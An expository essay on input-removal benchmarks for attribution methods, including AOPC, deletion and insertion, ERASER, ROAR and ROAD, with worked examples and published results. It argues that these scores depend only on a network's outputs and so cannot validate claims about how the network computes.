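# Whether input-removal benchmarks can validate claims about how neural networks compute

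## The difference between knowing which inputs matter and knowing how a network computes

A feature attribution method explains a neural network's output by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its contribution to that output. The numbers for one input make up an attribution map. An input-removal benchmark tests such a method by deleting the parts of the input that the map ranks highest, running the network again and measuring how far its performance falls. A large fall counts in the method's favour. Researchers sometimes also offer good scores as evidence that a method reveals the network's internal workings, which the benchmark does not examine. Whether the scores support that claim depends on what a network is, what an attribution map contains, and what people mean when they call an explanation faithful.

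### What a network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of simpler functions, called layers, applied one after another. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear rule, and passes the new numbers on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest score.

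A network that computes the absolute value function is small enough that we can know how it computes by following each step. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes the function as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer has two units, with weights 1 and −1. For the input −3, their activations are 0 and 3, and the second layer adds them to output 3.

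Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network, compute every activation exactly and intervene anywhere, and still not understand the system. They borrow three levels of explanation from David Marr's 1982 work on information-processing machines: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. For a neural network, the implementation is matrix multiplication on a chip, and people know essentially everything about it, but they usually don't know the algorithm.

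### Where attribution numbers come from

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "kingfisher". An attribution map for that label gives each pixel a number, usually shown as a heat map over the picture. The high numbers might be on the beak or on the river behind the bird. It would be useful to know if they were on the river, because a classifier that depends on rivers is likely to fail on a kingfisher in a garden.

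For text, an attribution map gives each word a score. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) studied a network that answers questions about pictures. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the network correctly answered "very". The attribution map put most of the credit on a few words such as "how" and "bricks". The network still answered "very" when the researchers changed low-scoring words to ask how spherical the bricks were, or how fast they were speaking.

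Four methods recur in the literature on removal benchmarks:

- Input gradients are the derivatives of the output score with respect to each input value, so a pixel's number is the rate at which the score would move if that pixel changed very slightly.
- Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates those derivatives along a straight line from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, and multiplies each total by the distance that input value has travelled.
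- Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of a late layer that still preserves the layout of the image, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and discards negative values.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards, each unit dividing its share among the units that fed it, typically in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays constant from layer to layer.

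Integrated Gradients has a compact formula. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the number for input part i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

and the numbers for all parts add up to F(x) − F(x′). The baseline makes a real difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the function x₁ × x₂ at the point where both inputs equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets nothing and the second gets everything. Both answers are correct, since one divides up the change from (0, 0) and the other the change from (1, 0). Even a modest statement about which inputs matter therefore contains a silent "compared with what".

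Grad-CAM and LRP use internal activations to produce their maps, which may be part of why the maps seem to describe what happens inside the network. But each map still only assigns numbers to parts of the input.

### Four claims of rising strength

People draw several conclusions from attribution maps and from related experiments, and these conclusions need different evidence. It helps to number them.

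1. These inputs matter most to this output.
2. The output will respond in this way when the inputs change.
3. These internal parts cause the behaviour.
4. These parts carry out this algorithm.

Claims 3 and 4 are mechanistic claims, meaning they are about which internal parts produce a behaviour and what each part computes. The list is ordered by how much each claim implies about the inside of the network, but a later claim doesn't always require the earlier ones. For example, someone could establish that a certain unit causes an answer (claim 3) without knowing which pixels or words matter to it (claim 1).

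For the brick question, claim 1 is that the network's answer depends on "how" and "bricks", and claim 2 is that the answer will stay the same if an adjective is changed. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested claims of the second kind on a large scale. They replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had low attribution, such as "childhood" or "copyrights", and the network kept the same answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. They also built meaningless prefixes out of words with high attribution. Putting "in not many words" in front of every question cut accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. The network answered only 19% of questions correctly no matter which of the three such prefixes was used, compared with 46.9% for three prefixes made of words with low attribution. These results are good evidence that the attributions could help predict how the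 network would behave.

The same researchers suspect that generic words like "how" and "many" determine the type of answer, and that the network then chooses among the few answers of that type that fit the image. This is a version of claim 4, and they are right to present it only as a suspicion. The word-swapping experiments fit this account, but they would also fit a network that had simply stored many associations between question words and answers.

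Supporting claim 3 would require intervening inside the network, for instance by switching off certain units and checking whether "very" disappears. Claim 4 requires more. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a valid mechanistic interpretation must match both the network's outputs and what the corresponding components compute at each step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes claims 3 and 4 in similar terms, saying that showing that an internal intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than identifying the mechanism precisely.

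Someone can establish claims 1 and 2 about a pocket calculator without learning how it multiplies. If they enter 7 × 8 and get 56, a few more trials will show that the digits and the operation key matter, that the force of the keypress does not, and that changing the 8 to a 9 raises the answer by 7. Integrated Gradients, applied to multiplication with a baseline of zero, assigns 28 to each factor, which correctly adds up to 56. These results don't show whether the chip adds eight 7s together, shifts and adds binary digits, or looks up the product in a stored table. If someone opened the case, cut a connection and found that every product now came out as zero, that would establish claim 3 for the connection but still not identify the algorithm. The algorithm matters in practice because a table that stops at 99 × 99 will fail on larger numbers, and a user who had only tried small ones would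 have had no warning.

### Two senses of "faithful"

Much of the confusion between these claims comes from the word "faithfulness". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of why the model made it, and suggests that this may be the worst outcome.

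Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the network decided. They conclude that neither human judgement nor user performance can measure faithfulness. They add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation that simplifies a network will depart from it on some inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both points.

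The definition refers to reasoning, but many of the tests that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature, including removal tests, record behaviour. In an erasure test, the experimenter deletes the words that an explanation marks as most relevant and expects the decision to change. Inferring reasoning from behaviour requires something like what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list it as a premise of existing work and leave the question of whether it holds for later. The assumption is false in general, and Olah gives sorting as a counterexample, since many different algorithms produce the same sorted list.

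Later authors have used "faithfulness" for all four claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, which covers claims 1 and 2. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies the word to a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Such a circuit is faithful if performance holds when the experimenter disables everything outside it, which matches claim 3. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for claim 4, defining it as the extent to which the intermediate activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's own.

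Even the behavioural end of this range is unsettled. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures:

- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the output score when only the highlighted words remain. A small drop is good.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted words are gone. A large drop is good.

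They prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for a positive verdict. An explanation that highlights only "superb" does well on sufficiency, because that word alone produces the verdict, but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves the verdict unchanged. Calling an explanation "faithful" without naming the measure is therefore incomplete, even for someone who cares only about behaviour.

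Two senses of faithfulness are enough to discuss what removal benchmarks can validate. An explanation is behaviourally faithful to the extent that it matches how the network's output responds to changed inputs, and mechanistically faithful to the extent that it matches the internal steps by which the network reaches its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw nearly the same distinction, but their behavioural sense concerns explanations that produce their own outputs. An attribution map does this only once someone adds a rule for turning its numbers into predictions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts their distinction and notes that explanation methods applied to trained networks typically aim for behavioural faithfulness.

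Olah trained a transcoder on the absolute value network. A transcoder is a substitute that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input while keeping few units active. He made one data point recur in about 5% of the training examples, and the transcoder developed a unit that responds specifically to that point and directly produces the matching output. The original network has no such unit and treats the point like any other, so the transcoder had memorised an output that the network computes. Olah calls the work preliminary, and the network is a toy model, but the result is enough to show that a close match in outputs does not guarantee a match in mechanism.

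### Why the distinction matters in 2026

US law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and Shanklin and colleagues describe proposals to produce these notices with attribution methods. A sound version of claim 1 or 2 would arguably be enough for this purpose, and the loan applicant may never need claim 4. Safety work often requires more. Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient on its own for explaining internal computation. They think mechanistic analysis is most necessary for tasks such as finding intentions that a model's outputs conceal, or verifying that it lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present.

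Researchers now also run much the same attribution calculations on a network's internal activations and connections, and use the results to decide where a mechanism lies. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* combines Integrated Gradients with an existing technique for choosing which connections belong in a circuit. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses a more interpretable replacement model to produce "attribution graphs" of the intermediate steps behind a language model's response. The question of faithfulness applies to these tools too. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that the type of replacement model used in *Circuit Tracing* can match the behaviour of a toy model while representing its known multi-step computation as a sum of single steps.

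If a laboratory chooses an attribution method by its benchmark score, and the score rewards something other than information about the network, the error may carry over into the circuits and audits that depend on the method. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) raises this concern about ROAR, a removal benchmark that trains a new network on the reduced inputs. Its experiments cover image classifiers and do not trace an error to a mistaken circuit.

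## How to run an input-removal benchmark and read its score

Input-removal benchmarks differ in their details, but most follow a procedure that Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. To score an attribution method on one input, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the intact input, note which class it predicts, and record the output score for that class.
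2. Compute the attribution map for that class and rank the parts of the input from the highest number to the lowest.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked part with a replacement value, run the network again, and record the score for the same class.
4. Overwrite the next part too, and carry on down the ranking until all the parts, or some fixed share of them, are gone.
5. Plot the recorded scores against the share of parts removed, and reduce the curve to a single number.

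The experimenter tracks the score for the class the network first predicted. If the prediction changes from "kingfisher" to "heron" after the third removal, the experimenter still records the score for "kingfisher". The final result is an average over many inputs.

Samek and colleagues cut each photograph into 9 × 9 pixel squares and overwrote the 100 highest-ranked squares with random values, which replaced 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and also removed squares in random order for comparison. LRP, which several of the researchers had helped develop, did best on all three datasets. Maps based on input gradients did worse than the random order on one dataset.

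### The formulas

One way to summarise the curve is the average drop in the score, which Samek and colleagues call the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here f is the network's score for the class, x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals, and L is the total number of removals. The experimenter then averages this quantity over the dataset. A high AOPC is good because it means the score fell early.

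Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measure the area under the curve instead. Their deletion score is the area under the class probability as the fraction of removed pixels goes from 0 to 1. With L equal steps and straight lines between the points, that area is

deletion = 1/L × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ ½ [f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

and a low value is good. Their insertion score works in the opposite direction. The experimenter starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels from the top of the ranking down, and measures the area under the rising curve with the same formula. A high value is good.

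The same paper introduces an attribution method, also called RISE, that covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. With the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, while Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.677.

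When two rankings are compared on a single input, AOPC and deletion always give the better score to the same ranking, provided that the experimenter uses the same steps and removes the whole input. Every ranking then starts from the same intact input and ends at the same fully overwritten one, so only the scores in between can differ, and both formulas depend on their sum. If the removals stop early, as in the experiments of Samek and colleagues, the two measures can disagree.

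For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, score "rationales", which are the snippets of a text that support an answer. Write m(x) for the probability of the predicted class given the text x, r for the rationale, and x∖r for the text without it. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. A negative value of either means the network became more confident after losing part of the text.

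An attribution map gives every word a number and doesn't mark out a snippet, so DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-ranked words, as many as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. To avoid relying on one cut-off, they also compute an aggregate over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

aggregate comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σₖ₌₀^|B| [m(x) − m(x∖rₖ)]

where |B| = 5 is the number of cut-offs, rₖ is the set of words above the k-th cut-off, and r₀ is empty. The aggregate for sufficiency has the same form. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, remove one word at a time, and comprehensiveness then becomes the same formula as AOPC.

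### A worked example

Suppose a network gives its predicted class a score of 0.9 on an input with four features. Two attribution methods produce feature rankings A and B, and the experimenter removes the features in each order.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under ranking A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score under ranking B | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

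A scores better than B on both measures, with a larger mean drop and a smaller deletion area. Under A, the drops from 0.9 are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the mean drop is 2.5/5 = 0.50. Under B, they are 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, so the mean is 1.65/5 = 0.33. The deletion area is (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15)/4 = 0.375 for A and (0.875 + 0.775 + 0.50 + 0.20)/4 = 0.5875 for B.

A's win shows that, on this input and with this replacement value, removing features in A's order lowers the network's score sooner than removing them in B's order. This supports a comparative version of claim 1, that A is a better guide than B to which features the output depends on. It doesn't show that A is the best possible ranking, since four features have 24 possible orders and the experimenter tried two. The experimenter got the numbers by running the network on eight versions of the input and reading the outputs,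 and didn't need to look at any activations.

If B is A in reverse, the same table also gives the sufficiency scores, because keeping only A's top feature is the same as removing B's top three. Keeping zero, one, two, three and four of A's features gives scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9, so A's mean sufficiency over these five points is 0.33. B's is 0.50, so A again does better, since lower sufficiency is better.

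A score of 0.50 means little on its own, because it depends on the network's initial confidence and how robust it is to missing features. DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Its aggregate comprehensiveness was 0.187 on film reviews and 0.437 on a dataset of sentence pairs. The networks and texts were different, so the higher score isn't evidence that LIME explained the sentence pairs better. The useful comparison is with a random order on the same network and dataset, which scored 0.058 on the reviews and 0.081 on the sentence pairs.

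Zhou and Shah provide something close to an upper reference point by using a computer to search directly for the ranking with the best score. They did this for a network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, searching for rankings with both high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The best ranking they found had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.218 for a random order, 0.525 for Integrated Gradients and 0.682 for LIME. LIME therefore covered almost nine-tenths of the distance from the random order to the best ranking found. The search was approximate, so better rankings may exist.

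### Testing the numbers as well as their order

Zhou and Shah also prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how an attribution map ranks the features. A map that gives four features 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.74, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, although the second map attributes nearly all the importance to the first feature.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) define in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, does test the numbers:

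infidelity = 𝔼 [(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attribution numbers, I is a change that the experimenter subtracts from the input, and 𝔼 is the average over a chosen distribution of such changes. The term I · φ is the drop in output that the map predicts, calculated as the sum of each feature's change times its attribution number. If present features are coded as 1 and absent ones as 0, this is the sum of the attribution numbers for the removed features. Low infidelity is good.

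Both maps produce ranking A from the worked example. Over A's four removals, the first map predicts drops of 0.40, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.80. The actual drops were 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, so its infidelity is 0.0001. The second map predicts 0.74, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.80, and its infidelity is about 0.038.

The result depends heavily on which changes the experimenter tries. Suppose again that B is A in reverse, but the experimenter uses B's four removals. The first map now predicts drops of 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, while the actual drops were 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80. Its infidelity rises about a hundredfold, to 0.010. The main reason is that removing A's second feature causes a drop of 0.2 when the third and fourth are still present and 0.4 when they are gone, so no single number for that feature can be right in both cases.

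Yeh and colleagues show that several well-known attribution methods are each optimal for some choice of changes to the input. For vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, the input gradient is the best possible map. If the only change is the whole jump to a baseline, any map whose numbers add up to the total change in output has zero infidelity, and this includes Integrated Gradients. Its numbers already include the distance each feature travels, so the experimenter adds them up without multiplying by that distance again. A method can therefore score better than others on infidelity partly because the test changes resemble the ones in its definition.

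### Choices the experimenter has to make

The replacement value matters for the same reason as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. Painting a crow's pixels black removes very little, because they are already dark. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred image to avoid the sharp edges that restored pixels would have on a blank canvas. Those edges can mislead the classifier, so that an oval patch might look like a balloon.

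Samek and colleagues prefer random values because they consider a region highly relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowers the score. For text, Zhou and Shah delete the word, which is popular but can leave an ungrammatical sentence. They also list alternatives, such as replacing the word with a mask token or having a language model fill the gap.

The experimenter must also choose how much to remove at a time. Removing single pixels allows the finest ranking, but Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels may be nearly meaningless, since the neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information. They remove square patches instead, which also leaves far fewer combinations to try. However, a patch may cover part of the bird and part of the river. For text, DeYoung and colleagues remove percentages of words so that they can compare datasets whose average input length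 ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Removing the most relevant parts first tests whether the output depends on the highest-ranked parts, and is usually the better choice for experimenters who want to know what a decision is based on. Removing the least relevant parts first tests whether the network can do without them, so a slow fall in the output is good. This order suits experimenters who want to know what they can safely ignore. The two tests can give conflicting results when the input repeats itself, as in the film review with both "superb" and "excellent".

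The recorded output can be a probability or a logit, which is the score a network gives a class before it converts its scores into probabilities. The choice can change which removal looks more damaging. In a network with two classes and a single logit, a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the logit by 2.3, while a much larger fall in probability, from 0.6 to 0.5, lowers it by only 0.4. Logits can therefore show a loss of evidence that barely changes the probability when a network is very confident. Probabilities are closer to what a user sees, and they also depend on the scores of other classes, so the probability of "kingfisher" can fall because the logit for "heron" has risen. DeYoung and colleagues use probabilities, while Sarpong and Commey define attributions for classifiers in terms of logits.

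The last choice is whether to retrain the network. Without retraining, every score comes from the network that the attribution map is supposed to explain, and the benchmark needs only some extra runs. The argument for retraining is that the original network never learned to handle inputs with parts removed.

### ROAR and its original results

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made that argument in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. If accuracy falls after a removal, they wrote, it is unclear whether the network has lost useful information or is reacting to the distribution shift. Their answer was ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which works as follows:

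1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
3. Choose a fraction t. In every image, replace the top-ranked fraction t of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same design, from random initial weights, on the altered training images. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
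5. Repeat the training until there are five such networks, and average their accuracies.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for t = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and plot accuracy against t.

The attribution method whose removals cause the sharpest fall in accuracy scores highest. Hooker and colleagues ran the same procedure with two controls that use no information about the network. One removed pixels at random, and the other used a Sobel filter, a standard formula for finding edges in an image.

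"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tests ROAR (remove and retrain) on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. It ranks the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, and removes them in that order. Accuracy falls quickly if the model is not retrained, which makes the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy holds steady until all twelve uninformative features are gone, then falls.

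In this example, all 16 features share a source of noise, so a linear model fitted to them will generally use the twelve "uninformative" features to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model therefore depends on those twelve, and its accuracy should fall when they are removed. Although the ranking was a bad guide to where the information about the label was, it was not obviously a bad guide to what the model used.

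The main experiments used ResNet-50 and photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of estimating importance. They produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Some of the datasets were for a variant test that kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest.

On ImageNet, the network was 76.68% accurate on intact images. In the random control, which removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop to 0.5% therefore didn't come from a lack of usable information in the remaining pixels.

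The second surprise was that the attribution methods did so badly. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks with 90% of the pixels removed, where lower is better. Guided Backprop is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

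| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random order | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Input gradients | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
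| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

On all three datasets, removing the pixels that input gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest did less damage than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues say this held for every fraction they tried, but their results include small exceptions. With 10% of pixels removed, Guided Backprop led to lower accuracy than random removal on Birdsnap (58.47% against 60.11%) and Food 101 (80.06% against 80.66%). Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the noisy maps without squaring them, was no better than the simple methods, although it needs 15 times as many maps.

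Part of the difference came from how the ranking treated negative numbers. Ranking by signed value puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom, so they are removed last. Squaring the numbers first moves those pixels towards the top, and this alone lifted the three simple methods slightly above the random order. Squaring doesn't explain most of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues left as an open question. They noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

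Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attribution map. They argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. They hoped to detect such redundancy by removing different fractions of the pixels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy.

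### ROAD's way of filling the gaps

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and a retrained network can learn to recognise a class from the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias) in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to deal with both problems. ROAD fills in the removed pixels so that a network can hardly detect where they were, and skips the retraining.

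The filling method, noisy linear imputation, sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the removed pixel gets a brightness of 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When two neighbouring pixels are removed, each one's value depends on the other's, so the method solves the equations for all the removed pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings.

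Rong and colleagues tested whether the order of pixel removal changes how attribution methods rank. They used eight methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ranked them once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. They then compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed value and retrained the network, the correlation was −0.01. For example, of four methods based on Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last in one order and first in the other. Noisy linear imputation raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without it. They don't think perfect agreement is necessarily desirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

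The ROAD paper justified skipping retraining by comparing the rankings of attribution methods with and without it. When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed value, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 if the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.09 if the least relevant were. With imputation, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.94. This is good evidence that retraining changes the ranking little when the removed pixels are imputed well, at least for the methods tested. It doesn't establish that the ranking is correct, and Song and colleagues later urged caution in interpreting both ROAR and ROAD.

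Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33.3 seconds with ROAD on the same hardware, or about 0.9% as long. Nearly all of the time saved came from skipping retraining. The imputation made the benchmark slower, since using a fixed replacement value without retraining took only 18 seconds.

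## Why the scores cannot distinguish networks that behave alike

To calculate a deletion score, AOPC, comprehensiveness, sufficiency or infidelity, an experimenter needs an attribution map and the network's outputs on the intact input and on altered copies of it. The calculation uses nothing else from the network. If two networks give the same outputs, these scores can't distinguish them, however differently the networks compute.

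The proof is short. Suppose networks A and B compute the functions f_A and f_B. The experimenter fixes a ranking of the input's parts and a replacement value, which together settle what every altered input x⁽ᵏ⁾ looks like. If the two networks agree on all of these inputs, then

1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f_A(x⁽⁰⁾) − f_A(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f_B(x⁽⁰⁾) − f_B(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

so A and B have the same AOPC. The same substitution works in the other formulas. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, but the proof needs much less than that. They only have to agree on the L + 1 inputs that the benchmark uses.

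For two networks that behave alike, A and B, an attribution method may produce maps that rank the parts of the input differently, and these maps may get different scores. But each map gets the same score on both networks. If A's map scores better than B's on A, it also scores better on B, so its higher score is no reason to think that it describes A in particular.

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks. The network that the maps are supposed to explain affects the score only through its rankings. If two equivalent networks have the same rankings, their altered datasets are identical, and any difference in accuracy must come from chance in the retraining or from the experimenter choosing a different design for the new networks. The rankings don't have to come from a network at all. The Sobel edge filter, for example, can provide them.

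### Two networks that find the larger number

Two very small networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, which the scores cannot distinguish. Network A computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and network B computes ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When neither input is negative, both return the larger of the two. A starts with x₁ and adds any amount by which x₂ exceeds it, and B does the same with the inputs swapped.

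The table follows both networks as an experimenter removes parts of the input (3, 1), using zero as the replacement value.

| Input | A's units | A's output | B's units | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), intact | 3 and 0 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| (0, 1), x₁ removed | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (3, 0), x₂ removed | 3 and 0 | 3 | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0), both removed | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

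Removing x₁ first gives outputs of 3, 1 and 0, for an AOPC of 1.67 and a deletion area of 1.25. Removing x₂ first gives 3, 3 and 0, for an AOPC of 1 and a deletion area of 2.25. The ranking with x₁ on top correctly scores better, by the same margin for both networks.

A and B differ in their internal steps. On the intact input, the unit that computes the difference has a value of 0 in A and 2 in B, so switching it off would leave A's answer at 3 and reduce B's to 1. A correct description of B's intermediate values would therefore be false of A.

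A and B give the same outputs only on non-negative inputs, but many kinds of input are never negative, including pixel brightnesses and word counts. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines functional equivalence relative to a chosen set of inputs, and by that definition A and B are equivalent on the non-negative numbers.

### Methods that ignore the implementation on purpose

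Many attribution methods also give A and B the same map. The input gradient at (3, 1) is (1, 0) for both networks, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns (3, 0) to both. Integrated Gradients does so by design. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, includes an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks.

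The paper offers two reasons for the axiom. First, attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, and this definition doesn't refer to how the network is built. Second, a network may have more adjustable weights than it needs, so two different settings can produce the same function. The random starting weights can affect which setting training reaches, and it seems undesirable for an explanation to depend on them.

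Gradients satisfy the axiom because a derivative depends only on the function. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, and by the chain rule the product is the same for any layers that compute the same function. Methods such as LIME satisfy it because they use only the network's outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows that SmoothGrad and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, satisfy it too. The axiom is still in use. For example, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its new method satisfies it.

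A method that obeys this axiom can't show how a network computes its output. If the maps for A and B are always identical, nobody can tell from a map which network it came from, and therefore whether the difference unit was active. The same is true for any pair of equivalent networks.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who invented Integrated Gradients, did not claim that its scores could distinguish networks that behave alike. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier version of the work, they considered examining a network the way a programmer reads code, but this seemed hard, so they probed it with altered inputs instead. They also warned that attributions cannot represent interactions, such as a molecule binding only if it has both a certain atom and a certain bond. At the end of the later paper, they acknowledged that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

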